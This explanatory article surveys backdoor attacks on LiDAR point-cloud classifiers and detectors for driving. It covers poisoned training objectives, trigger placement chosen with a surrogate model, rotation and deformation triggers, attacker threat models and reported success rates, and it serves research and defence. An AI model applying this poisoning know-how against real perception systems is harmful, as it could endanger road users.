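# Backdoor Triggers in LiDAR and 3D Point-Cloud Perception for Driving

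## What is a LiDAR point cloud, and what is a backdoor in a model that reads one?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Many automated vehicles carry a LiDAR alongside their cameras, and a neural network turns its measurements into a list of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. Developers train such networks on thousands of recorded scenes in which people have marked the objects by hand. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during this training, usually by altering part of the data. The network works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. It then makes the error the attacker chose, such as classifying a pedestrian as a car or leaving a car off the list.

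Researchers first built backdoors for image classifiers. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) presented theirs, in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, as the first for 3D data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) presented theirs, in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, as the first for the networks that find other road users.

### How a LiDAR produces points

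A LiDAR fires laser pulses in known directions and times how long each one takes to come back. If the delay is $\Delta t$, the reflecting surface lies at a distance

$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2n},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $n$ is the refractive index of air (about 1), and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. Distance and direction together fix a position in space, and the sensor stores that position as one point, which engineers call a return. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, describe the most popular automotive design of the time: a motor spins a set of lasers, each aimed at its own vertical angle, so that together they sweep a full circle. The result is a point cloud, a set of points in no particular order, each with three coordinates and usually an intensity, the strength of the recorded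 return.

Intensity depends on more than the object. Li and Ibanez-Guzman give the received power as approximately

$$P_r = E_p\,\frac{c\,\eta A_r}{2r^2}\,\beta\,T_r,$$

with $E_p$ the energy of the pulse, $\eta$ the efficiency of the system, $A_r$ the area of the receiving aperture and $T_r$ the loss in the air. The reflectance $\beta$ varies with the surface and with the angle at which the beam strikes it. The same jacket returns a quarter as much light at 40 metres as at 20. An attacker can therefore work with materials as well as shapes.

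Distant objects get few points mainly because the beams fan out. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated from measured beam angles that 43 beams of an 80-beam sensor cross the height of a passenger car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 and 10 at 80. The horizontal gaps between neighbouring pulses widen at the same rate, so doubling the distance should leave roughly a quarter of the points. That sensor concentrates its beams on the band where road users appear, and 80 evenly spaced beams would have given 14, 7 and 4 at those distances. Narrow objects return fewer points, and a bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many as a car at 40. Cui and colleagues mounted their sensors on a roadside bracket, so the exact counts will differ on a moving vehicle, but the beams fan out in the same way.

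In the *nuScenes* driving dataset, an object 3 metres away has up to 12,000 LiDAR points on it, and an object 80 metres away has up to 100 (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). *P2B* (2020), a study of object tracking, reports that an average sweep in KITTI, an older driving dataset, has about 120,000 points, yet about 34% of the cars have fewer than 50.

A trigger also returns fewer points as it gets farther from the sensor. The nuScenes sensor has 32 beams spread over a vertical angle of 40 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 0.9 metres apart at a distance of 40 metres, so an object half a metre tall on a car roof may return one row of points or none.

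### Two tasks and the data behind them

A classifier takes the points of a single object and gives them one label. It is usually tested on ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models of man-made objects in 40 categories, 9,843 of them for training (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016). Their paper, *PointNet*, also uses ShapeNet, another collection of CAD models, for labelling the parts of an object. Researchers sample points from the surfaces of these models, typically about a thousand per object. The resulting cloud normally covers the object from every side, with no road underneath and nothing blocking the view. A backdoor that works on ModelNet40 therefore shows that the network can learn the association, but gives little evidence about whether a spinning sensor 30 metres away would pick up the trigger.

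A detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a 3D box (position, length, width, height and heading) and a confidence score. KITTI, one of the two dominant datasets, was recorded around Karlsruhe with a 64-beam LiDAR. It has 7,481 training and 7,518 test samples, and its detection classes are cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) explain in *PointPillars* that KITTI's annotators drew boxes only around objects visible in the camera image, so the convention is to discard every LiDAR point that falls outside that image. In practice, a KITTI detector therefore covers only the area in front of the car.

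nuScenes covers the full circle. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, of which 700 are for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, as *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out. Annotators labelled 23 classes, and the detection task uses 10 of them. The rules let a detector use the last half second of data. At 20 sweeps a second that comes to about ten sweeps, which partly makes up for the sparser sensor.

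KITTI and nuScenes both score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, averaged over classes. They differ in how they match predictions to objects. The KITTI convention requires the predicted box to overlap the true box sufficiently. On nuScenes, the centre of the predicted box must lie within a set distance of the true centre, and the score averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The mAPs from the two datasets are therefore not comparable. If a backdoor halves a box's length but leaves its centre correct, the box still counts as a match on nuScenes, and only the separate error measures that Caesar and colleagues compute for matched boxes could expose the change.

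### How networks read the points

An image is a grid, and a network can rely on each pixel having neighbours. A point cloud has no grid and no order, and the families of network differ mostly in how they cope with that. PointNet, the network that Qi and colleagues introduced, handles the points one at a time. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) condenses it to one line:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\max_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big).$$

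In PointNet, a small network $\phi$ turns each point into a long vector of features. The model keeps only the maximum of each feature over all points, and a second network $\rho$ turns these maxima into class scores. Since a maximum does not depend on order, shuffling the points does not change the scores. PointNet++, its successor, repeats the operation over nested neighbourhoods of points and so picks up local shape, which PointNet largely ignores.

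The maximum matters for security because it limits which points can affect the output. With $K$ features, at most $K$ points can supply a maximum, and Qi and colleagues prove that these critical points alone determine the output. Extra points that exceed no existing maximum have no effect. Qi and colleagues therefore expected robustness against stray or missing points, which is reasonable for random noise. But an adversary can choose points deliberately, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports experiments that fooled these networks, with methods that included attacking the critical points. Backdoor training teaches the network to give the trigger's points large feature values, so a few of them can outweigh several hundred ordinary points.

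Detectors process a hundred times as many points, and most of them sort the points into cells first. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) divides the space in front of the car into cells called voxels, each 0.4 metres high and 0.2 metres on each side. There are about 1.4 million of them, and typically more than 90% of such cells are empty. Where a cell holds more than 35 points, VoxelNet keeps a random 35. A miniature PointNet summarises each occupied cell, 3D convolutions combine neighbouring cells, and a final stage proposes bounding boxes. PointPillars drops the vertical division and sorts points into columns 0.16 metres square. It summarises each column as a vector and arranges the vectors as an overhead image, which ordinary image networks can process. Lang and colleagues report that it processes 62 scenes a second, against 4.4 for VoxelNet. Zhang and colleagues describe another family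 of methods, which projects the cloud onto a 2D grid with hand-designed features such as the mean height of the points in a cell.

Point-based detectors work directly on the points instead of grouping them into cells. Parsons and Li (2026) give two examples in *MIRAGE*. PointRCNN first decides whether each point belongs to an object, then builds boxes from the points that do and refines them in a second stage. 3DSSD gets from points to boxes in one stage. Cells make it harder for an attacker to design a trigger by calculation. In a voxel detector, a point that moves a few centimetres either stays in its cell or jumps to the next, and such jumps spoil the gradients, the slopes that tell an optimiser which way to shift a point. Parsons and Li therefore designed their trigger on 3DSSD, though the detectors they attacked use voxels and pillars.

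### The poisoned training objective

Training a network means choosing its parameters $\Theta$ to make a loss $L$ as small as possible, where the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Suppose an attacker slips some altered samples into the training set. Let $T(x)$ be the point cloud $x$ with the trigger added and $y^*$ the output the attacker wants. The trainer then solves

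$$\min_{\Theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\Theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in S_p} L\big(f_\Theta(T(x)),\,y^{*}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{clean}}$ is the untouched data and $S_p$ the set of samples the attacker has altered. Xiang and colleagues write this as a single sum over the combined training set, which is how it looks from the trainer's chair. The attacker minimises nothing here. The trainer does all the work, with the usual software, and has no reason to notice that part of the sum has another author.

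If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, then the training loss divided by the number of samples is $(1-\rho)$ times the average clean loss plus $\rho$ times the average loss on triggered samples. At a rate of 1%, the clean part has 99 times the weight, but the network can usually still learn the backdoor. Clean samples do not contain the trigger, so what the network does when the trigger is present does not affect the clean loss. Clean samples also make the backdoor more specific, because ordinary cars with correct labels train the network to give the false answer only for triggered cars. The two parts conflict when the trigger resembles something common in clean data. If the attacker chose a roof box, for example, every correctly labelled car with a roof box would train the network against the backdoor.

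For a classifier, $y^*$ is another class. For a detector, the label of a scene is its set of boxes, and the loss combines the classification error at each candidate position with the error between the predicted and true boxes. An attacker can delete a car's box to train the detector to miss the car when the trigger is present, change the box's dimensions to make it predict the wrong size, or give the box a false class to make it predict that class. Research on poisoning calls these dirty-label attacks because the annotation no longer matches the scene. In a clean-label attack, $y^*$ is the correct label, so the attacker has to place the trigger on samples that already belong to the target class.

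An attacker wants the finished model to produce the chosen output when the trigger is present and to keep its normal accuracy when the trigger is absent, since a routine check on clean validation data could otherwise reveal the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This is straightforward to count for a classifier, but for a detector it depends on each study's rule for when a car counts as missed.

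Poisoning rates are also hard to compare for detectors. The rate is normally the share of annotated frames that the attacker altered, where a frame is a snapshot of one moment. An annotated frame in nuScenes has on average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so two attackers who each alter 1% of the frames may have put the trigger on very different numbers of cars.

### Who could plant one

Zhang and colleagues describe commercial practices that make backdoor attacks possible. Developers train on public datasets, gather recordings from owners of self-driving cars (who usually annotate the boxes themselves), and rent training from cloud services such as Microsoft Azure Machine Learning or Google Vertex AI. Parsons and Li add an attacker who touches no files but leaves an object where data-collection vehicles will record it. Most of these attackers would first train a surrogate model to stand in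 for the victim's network, then use it to design the trigger.

| Who | Controls | Has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Their own recordings, and the labels if contributors annotate | Enough to build a useful surrogate, so data similar to the victim's and perhaps the architecture |
| Publisher of a dataset | Every point and box in the release | Little about who will train on it, though a guess at the architecture helps |
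| Employee of a contracted training service | The customer's data, and possibly the training code and finished weights | Nothing that the job does not already supply |
| Person who places objects on recording routes | The physical scene only | Where the vehicles drive, and which class the annotators will assign to the object's carrier |

The published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Xiang and colleagues assume that the contributor doesn't know the victim's architecture, loss function or clean data, but that the contributor's data follow the same distribution as everyone else's. That is easy to arrange within one benchmark but harder for an outsider with a different sensor. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's detector. They reason that some companies publish their driving software and that an employee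 might leak the design. Parsons and Li list this attack as black-box in their comparison of earlier work, although they define a black-box attacker as one without access to the architecture.

An object planted along the recording route is the most worrying case in principle. A company that drives its own cars and checks its own annotations has closed off the other ways to attack its training data, but its vehicles still have to use public roads. If the planted object sits on a car, the annotators will draw a correct box around that car and pass the sample. However, Parsons and Li inserted their trigger digitally into existing datasets and leave open whether a real object would work. The attacker would also have to get the object onto enough of the cars that end up in the training set.

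After planting the backdoor, the attacker must also make the trigger appear in front of the victim's sensor once the model is in use on the road. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can park a car and put objects on it.

### Backdoors and evasion attacks

An evasion attack happens after training. The attacker looks for an input on which a model trained on clean data fails. The input can be an adversarial object, whose shape an optimiser has tuned until the detector misses it. The attacker can also spoof the LiDAR by firing laser pulses at the sensor so that it records surfaces that do not exist. Spoofing works because the sensor cannot distinguish its own echoes from well-timed light from other sources. Li and Ibanez-Guzman mention strong sunlight and other vehicles' LiDARs as unintentional sources of the same interference.

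Evasion exploits mistakes the model already makes, so the attacker usually needs the model itself or a close copy. Xiang and colleagues argue that this makes evasion a weak threat to point-cloud classifiers, because the attacks transfer badly between models. An altered cloud that fools one network does not reliably fool another, even when the two share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting values. A likely reason is that the two networks rely on different critical points, so disturbing a point that decides the answer in one network does nothing in the other. The best transfer method they cite succeeded less than 65% of the time, even with access to the victim's training data. A backdoor avoids this problem because the victim's own training installs the weakness.

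That argument is from 2021 and concerns classifiers of single objects, and it holds up only in part. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) attacked LiDAR detectors by faking shadows, the empty patches in a point cloud behind objects, where no pulse arrives. They laid out mirror sheets, which deflect the laser light and leave a hole in the cloud. In physical tests at 10 metres, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases against PointPillars and in 98% against a version of SECOND, a voxel detector. In simulation it reached 100% between 11 and 21 metres across several models. Since an attacker can already cause a detector serious problems with a mirror sheet and no access to training data, a backdoor has to offer something more to be worth the trouble. It lets the attacker choose the trigger and the failure in advance, and the trigger can be an everyday object.

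The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse in an experiment. A detector with a backdoor may miss a car with a large ball on its roof, but a clean detector may miss it too because the car looks unusual. Researchers can separate the two effects with an unpoisoned control, which is the same architecture trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered scenes. If the backdoored model misses 90% of the triggered cars and the clean one misses 30%, the poisoning accounts for about 60 percentage points and the ball itself for the other 30. Without that control, the attack's success rate is only an upper limit on the backdoor's effect.

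## How can a small added cluster of points control a classifier?

Xiang and colleagues planted their backdoor by adding a small clump of points near an object. A point cloud has no pixels to overwrite, so an attacker has to add, delete or move points. Deletions and shifts depend on the points an object already has, so they would differ from object to object. Added points can form much the same pattern each time, which gives the network something consistent to learn. They can also represent a physical object, such as a ball that a pedestrian carries.

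### The shape of the cluster and its location

The attacker picks a source class and a target class, say chairs and toilets, and wants any chair with the trigger to come out as a toilet. The trigger $V$ has $n'$ points, each the sum of an offset and a common location, and the attacker simply adds them to the object's cloud $X$:

$$V=\{u_i+c \,:\, i=1,\dots,n'\},\qquad m(X;V)=X\cup V.$$

The offsets $u_i$ describe the clump's shape around its centre, and $c$ is the centre's position relative to the object. Xiang and colleagues choose the shape and location separately because the location largely determines whether the victim's network learns the backdoor, while the shape mostly affects whether the points survive any data cleaning by the trainer.

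To find the location, the attacker trains a surrogate PointNet on a small clean dataset and then solves

$$\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s} d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s} p\big(t\mid X\cup\{c\}\big)\ \ge\ \epsilon_0+\epsilon .$$

Here $D_s$ is the attacker's set of clean source-class objects, $d(c,X)$ is the distance from $c$ to the nearest point of the object, and $p(t\mid\cdot)$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class $t$. The constant $\epsilon_0$ is the average of that probability before the attacker adds a point. The attacker looks for the spot closest to the chairs where one extra point slightly raises the surrogate's probability for "toilet". Closeness matters because the classifier never receives points outside the object's box.

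Xiang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.02, so the extra point has to raise the average probability by only two percentage points. That is far too little to fool the surrogate, but the attack doesn't need to fool it. Two networks trained on similar data will usually classify a typical chair and a typical toilet the same way, even if their boundaries between the classes differ. An evasion attack has to cross the victim's actual boundary, whereas a backdoor attacker only needs to know which direction leads toward the target class, because the victim's own training moves the boundary.

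To test whether searching for the best location helped, the researchers trained 50 chair-to-toilet attacks with the cluster at random locations, keeping the average distance to the chairs the same. The optimised location succeeded on 94% of chairs. The best random location reached 91%, and some did badly. A random location can therefore work almost as well, but the attacker cannot know in advance which ones will.

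Xiang and colleagues tune the spacing of the cluster's points to match the object around it, because some filters (covered in a later section) delete points with unusual spacing. They tried four shapes: a regular grid of 32 points on a small sphere, without this tuning; 32 random points on a sphere; 32 random points inside a ball; and points on one half of a sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces a sensor. In the last three, the points vary at random from one object to the next. With the location fixed, average success on ModelNet40 was between 93.2% and 96.9% for every combination of shape and network. An attacker who uses a real object as the trigger needs the backdoor to tolerate such variation, because a real object never returns exactly the same points twice.

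### What the experiment found

Xiang and colleagues gave 1,000 of ModelNet40's training objects, chosen at random, to the attacker and left 8,843 for the trainer. They tested seven pairs of source and target classes, including cone to lamp and airplane to wardrobe. For each pair, the attacker added 15 source-class objects to the training set, each with the trigger inserted and the label changed to the target class, for a poisoning rate of 0.17%. Each object had 2,048 points before the attacker inserted the trigger cluster, and the networks received a random 1,024 of the total, which left out about half of the trigger points.

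For the second dataset, which came from a real sensor, the researchers cut labelled objects out of KITTI scenes, rotated them to a common orientation and merged them into two classes, vehicle and human. The attacker added 30 poisoned objects to 1,800 clean ones, and the networks took 128 points per object as input.

Xiang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of source-class test objects that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. The rate was at least 87% for every attack across the two datasets, four shapes and three networks. Averaged over the four shapes on ModelNet40, it was 95.2% on PointNet, 95.5% on PointNet++ and 94.2% on DGCNN, a network that links neighbouring points into a graph. The trigger location was always chosen using a PointNet surrogate, yet it worked about as well on the other two architectures. Clean accuracy was never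 more than 1.3 percentage points below that of networks trained without poison, which scored 88.5%, 91.5% and 91.4%.

Small differences between these rates mean little. The cone-to-lamp rates are all multiples of five, which suggests that there were 20 test cones, so each cone would change the rate by five percentage points.

The attack also works with few poisoned objects and few added points. For the three pairs the researchers examined more closely, eight poisoned objects were enough for more than 80% success. Success also stayed above 80% when they cut the cluster to as few as five points. When half the points are randomly removed, the chance that none of the five remains is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and success dropped by about that much.

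Xiang and colleagues report no unpoisoned control, but their evasion attacks are a rough substitute. They added 32 points to each test object, tuned the positions on the surrogate until it predicted the target class, and tested the results on networks trained on clean data. On ModelNet40 these attacks succeeded at most 45% of the time on PointNet++ and 40.5% on DGCNN, and almost never for several pairs. On the KITTI pairs the highest success rate was 1.3%. Points tuned to each object should fool a clean network more often than one fixed cluster would, so the poisoning probably accounts for most of the backdoor's success rate of 87% or more.

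*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the attack on eight pairs of classes, five of them new, to test a defence. The defence divides the space around an object into eight blocks, deletes one block at a time and compares the network's outputs. It reduced the attack's success rate to 14% or less on seven of the eight pairs, and the networks mostly returned to the correct class. This fits a trigger whose effect comes from one small region, since deleting that region removes the effect. The exception was car to plant, where PointNet still predicted the attacker's class 94% of the time.

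### Why a few points are enough

A small cluster can control PointNet mostly because the network keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. Suppose a pedestrian's cloud has 1,000 points and the network computes six features for each point (a real PointNet computes many more). All the numbers here are invented. The second column gives the largest value of each feature over the pedestrian's own points, and the next two columns give the values for two points of an added cluster.

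| Feature | Pedestrian's maximum | Cluster point A | Cluster point B | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Suppose a simple final stage adds features 1, 2 and 6 to get a pedestrian score and features 3, 4 and 5 to get a car score. Without the cluster, the pedestrian score is 7.3 and the car score is 1.2. Adding the cluster leaves the pedestrian score at 7.3 but raises the car score to 9.2, so the classifier outputs "car". The cluster's two points raise three features that were nearly zero for the pedestrian. Because the network takes the maximum of each feature over all points, the thousand ordinary points don't lower these values. If it averaged instead, the two points would raise feature 3 by less than 0.01.

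Training on the poisoned data produces these large values because the cluster is the only thing that the mislabelled pedestrians share and ordinary ones lack. Xiang and colleagues looked for this effect in their PointNets by passing one triggered object from each of their 36 attacks through the poisoned network. They found trigger points among the critical points every time.

The example also explains why a cluster's location matters much more than its shape. Apart from an initial alignment step, PointNet computes each point's features from its coordinates alone. Points in a tight cluster therefore have nearly the same features, and the cluster behaves almost like one point repeated many times. This repetition makes the trigger more likely to survive random sampling. Rearranging the points within the cluster has little effect, but moving the whole cluster changes every point's features.

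This account is less complete for networks that use neighbouring points. PointNet++ picks a set of centre points, each as far as possible from those already picked, and summarises the neighbourhood around each. An isolated clump has a good chance of getting its own centre, and the summary of its neighbourhood then depends on how its points are spaced as well as where they are. DGCNN computes features from pairs of neighbouring points, and inside a dense clump the neighbours are mostly other trigger points. In both networks a cluster could therefore act through its local shape. However, changing the shape made little difference to the success rate on any of the three networks, so there is no evidence that the attack depends on it. The researchers show the critical points only for PointNet, so there is evidence that the attack works on the other two but little about how.

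### A ball in a fixed place

In the same year, *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler version and also presented it as the first backdoor in 3D. Later sections cover the paper's other attacks, which include a trigger that rotates the object and a variant that leaves the labels correct. The version that adds points is called PointBA-I, for "interaction", because the trigger imitates an object near the one of interest. The attacker replaces up to 5% of the points with points on a small sphere. With the cloud scaled to fit a cube of side 1, the sphere has a radius of 0.05 and sits near one corner.

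Li and colleagues' ball attack uses no surrogate model and does not search for a location. It also has no single source class, so the ball is meant to make the classifier label any object as the target class, which was toilet on ModelNet40. It poisons 5% of the training set, compared with 0.17% for the attack that uses a surrogate and a location search. Success on ModelNet40 was 99.3% on PointNet, 98.6% on PointNet++, 100% on DGCNN and 97.0% on PointCNN. Li and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. Their formula for success averages over the whole test distribution, so as written it also counts objects that already belong to the target class. On ModelNet10, a ten-class subset, the target was table, and tables make up 9.8% of the dataset. This has little effect on rates this high, but a network with no backdoor would score above zero.

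Comparing the two attacks suggests that searching for a good trigger location reduces the number of poisoned objects needed. A network will learn a trigger in an arbitrary corner of the cube from several hundred mislabelled objects, but with only 15, it helps to start from a location where added points already push the network toward the target class. Li and colleagues also report that other shapes, and even a single point, worked about as well as the ball, as expected from the explanation based on the maximum.

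Later work has made use of the dependence on position. Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, train one network with the same small sphere at four positions, each tied to its own target class. At test time, an attacker can then choose among four wrong answers by where they place the sphere. *STONE* poisons 1% of the training set in total, which is 98 objects for ModelNet40, or about 25 per target class.

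| Attack on ModelNet40 | Poisoned training objects | Trigger points among the 1,024 the network reads | Success on PointNet / PointNet++ / DGCNN (%) | Clean accuracy, same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, random points on a sphere, one source class | 15 | about 16 | 96.0 / 96.9 / 93.9 | 88.7 / 91.0 / 91.1 |
| Li and colleagues, ball in a corner, any source class | about 490 | up to 51 | 99.3 / 98.6 / 100 | 85.4 / 89.1 / 90.1 |
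| Shan and colleagues, one ball, four targets, any source class | 98 | about 10 | 94.4 / 95.6 / 97.5 | 86.5 / 89.7 / 91.6 |

The rows differ in their source classes, training set-ups and definitions of success, so the table shows how little poison each attack needed but doesn't rank the attacks. For the third row, Shan and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. A real trainer couldn't do this without knowing about the trigger. In the one case they checked, PointNet on ModelNet10, choosing by clean accuracy alone lowered attack success slightly, from 95.6% to 94.2%.

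To explain why the positions don't interfere with one another, they treat the trained network as a weighted vote in which each training object counts in proportion to its similarity to the new one. The probability of the target class is then

$$\varphi=\frac{A+B}{C+B},$$

where $A$ is the total similarity to clean objects of the target class, $C$ the total similarity to all clean objects, and $B$ the total similarity to the poisoned ones. With 40 equally common classes and no trigger, $\varphi$ is about $1/40$. A matching trigger makes $B$ large and pushes $\varphi$ toward 1. If the trigger moves a distance $d$ from its trained position, $B$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma L^2 d^2}$, with $\gamma$ and $L$ constants, and the vote returns to the clean answer. The derivation assumes that similarity falls off with distance in just this way, which is most of what it sets out to show, so the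 measurements have to carry the argument. They trained a PointNet with the sphere at one position, where the attack worked almost every time, and then tested the same sphere at six others. Success fell to about 5% at a distance that they give as 0.26 of the cube's side, though the coordinates they list work out to 0.35.

Li and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since success hardly changed when they shifted and scaled their ball at random. The results differ because they also varied the ball in the poisoned training objects, so their network learned a range of positions, while Shan and colleagues trained on one. An attacker who expects to place a real object imprecisely would therefore want the trigger's placement to vary in the training data too.

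Other recent work has mostly moved away from added clusters. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) move existing points instead, noting that added clusters can be easy to see and filter out. They still run PointBA-I for comparison, but with the ball at the centre of the cube, a trigger size of 3% of the points, and 10% of the training set poisoned. Results for "PointBA-I" in later papers may therefore come from a rather different attack than the original.

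*Information Blackhole* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors on autoencoders, networks that compress a cloud into a short code and rebuild it from that code. Ordinary data poisoning had only limited success, because the network tended to rebuild the triggered object as itself. The worked example suggests why a classifier is easier to attack. The pedestrian's 7.3 points of evidence were still there after the attack, but the car only had to score higher. An autoencoder has to output a complete shape, and whatever remains of the original object interferes with the backdoor.

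### From a CAD model to a street

Xiang and colleagues suggest that a cluster in traffic could be a solid object, such as the pedestrian's ball, or a puff of vehicle exhaust. Exhaust can produce stray returns, so someone inspecting the training data might take a digitally added clump for ordinary noise. In both of their datasets, however, the researchers added the clusters by computer, even to the KITTI objects, which came from a real sensor.

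The sizes are plausible. If the longest side of the object fills the cube, a ball of radius 0.05 is about 17 centimetres across on a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 45 centimetres across on a 4.5-metre car. But a LiDAR could miss the smaller ball. At 20 metres the beams of the nuScenes sensor, if evenly spaced, are about 0.45 metres apart, so the pedestrian's ball would more often than not fall between two of them. *MOBA* (2025), a study of triggers based on surface materials, similarly describes the sparse returns from hand-placed objects in earlier physical attacks as unreliable across angles and distances.

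This difficulty doesn't show up on ModelNet40, because a ball gets its share of the 1,024 points even when it sits behind the object. The KITTI test is more realistic, but Xiang and colleagues kept only objects with at least 256 points, which excludes the many cars with fewer than 50. On a car with 50 points, five percent is only two or three points. Of their trigger shapes, the half-sphere is closest to what a sensor would record of a ball. It was also the weakest shape on KITTI for all three networks, with an average success rate of 88.6% on PointNet++. This may be entirely because it has only about half as many points as the full sphere.

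Orientation and cropping are also easier for the attacker in benchmarks than on the road. Every benchmark object already faces the same way, so a location "beside the chair's left leg" means the same thing for all chairs. The KITTI objects were cropped using hand-drawn boxes. In a vehicle, the perception system would draw the box, and a tight one could cut off the ball before its points reach the classifier. A detector that reads the whole scene would receive the ball, but it has to locate the car before classifying it, and the attacker may want it to miss the car.

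## Can a rotation or a slight deformation act as the trigger?

A person or a filter can find a cluster of points added to the data. Later attacks add no points and instead move the ones an object already has or change what the sensor reported about them. Several of these attacks work about as well as the ball trigger on benchmarks, but most of these triggers could not appear on a real car on the road.

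### One rotation for every object

The rotation trigger that Li and colleagues built alongside their ball attack goes by the name PointBA-O, with O for orientation. It turns the whole object:

$$T(X)=XA,\qquad A=\text{rotation by }10^\circ\text{ about the vertical axis}.$$

The attacker rotates up to 5% of the training objects this way and gives them the target label. On ModelNet40, PointNet then classified rotated test objects as the target class 93.2% of the time, PointNet++ 94.7%, DGCNN 97.5% and PointCNN 93.1%.

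The network can learn this trigger because ModelNet's objects all stand in the same pose, so the clean data contain almost no chairs turned 10 degrees. A cone or a round vase looks the same after the turn and cannot carry the trigger, which may explain some of the failures. A turn of about 5 degrees was enough for a high success rate, 20 degrees gave 93.6%, and 40 degrees did no better. Randomly rotating the training objects about the same axis largely disables the trigger, as a later section shows.

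Fan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Be Careful with Rotation*, replace the rotation with a matrix that is almost the identity $I$:

$$T(x)=(I+N)\,x,\qquad \gamma=\sum_{i,j}N_{ij}.$$

The attack is called NRBdoor, for "noisy rotation", because rotation matrices estimated from sensor data are rarely exact. $N$ has a few small positive entries. An entry on the diagonal stretches the object along one axis, and an entry off the diagonal mostly slants it, like a stack of cards leaning over. To choose $N$, the attacker fixes the total $\gamma$, generates 20 random candidates, briefly trains the network on data poisoned with one of them, repeats this five times and keeps the candidate with the best score. The stated threat model lets the attacker alter only the data, but this search also requires the victim's architecture and training set. With 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the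 time on ModelNet40 for all three networks.

Tests on meshes (surfaces made of linked triangles) show why a slant can work as a trigger where a rotation fails. Ten random pure rotations succeeded 8.3% of the time on average against MeshCNN, a mesh classifier, while the noisy version succeeded 100% of the time. MeshCNN reads angles and length ratios, which change under a slant but not under a rotation.

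Uniform scaling would be the simplest deformation to use as a trigger. Fan and colleagues expected networks to have trouble learning it, because scaling is a routine processing step, so they steered their search toward off-diagonal matrix entries. Trainers usually rescale clouds to a standard size before passing them to a classifier, which removes any uniform change in size.

A trigger can also be too faint. In the mesh tests, clean accuracy fell when $\gamma$ dropped below 0.3. Fan and colleagues suggest that the network could then no longer separate the altered objects from ordinary ones, so the poisoned samples acted as mislabelled data. Making the trigger too faint therefore weakens the backdoor and also lowers the clean accuracy that is supposed to hide it.

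### Bending each object differently

Random rotation in training can reproduce a fixed rotation. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, therefore bend each object differently. The difference between rotating and bending can be seen in a row of points along the centre line of a 4.5-metre car, viewed from above. The rear bumper is at −1, the centre at 0 and the front bumper at 1, so one unit is 2.25 metres.

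Rotating the car 10 degrees to the left about its centre moves a point at position $x$ sideways by $x\sin 10^\circ$, or about $0.174x$. The row stays straight, and the distances between its points do not change.

For the local version, put one anchor point at the front bumper and another at the rear. The attacker turns each point by the same 10 degrees about each anchor separately, which gives two candidate positions, and averages them. The weight of each candidate falls with the distance between the point and that anchor:

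$$K(x,a)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-a\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad h=0.5.$$

The point at 0.3 lies 0.7 from the front anchor and 1.3 from the rear one, so the raw weights are $e^{-0.98}=0.375$ and $e^{-3.38}=0.034$. Dividing by their sum gives normalized weights of 0.917 and 0.083. Rotating about the front anchor moves the point 0.122 to the right, and rotating about the rear anchor moves it 0.226 to the left. The weighted average is $0.917\times0.122-0.083\times0.226\approx0.093$ to the right, or 21 centimetres.

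| Position on the centre line | Sideways shift, whole car rotated | Sideways shift, local version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 12 cm left | 21 cm right |
| 0.6 | 23 cm left | 15 cm right |
| 1 (front bumper) | 39 cm left | 0 |

The rear half bends the opposite way, so the straight line turns into a shallow S with its ends in place.

Gao and colleagues' attack, IRBA, does this in three dimensions with a rotation $R$ and a scaling $S$ about each of $W$ anchors. Because the normalised weights add up to one, the weighted average simplifies to

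$$\hat x=m(x)+RS\,\big(x-m(x)\big),$$

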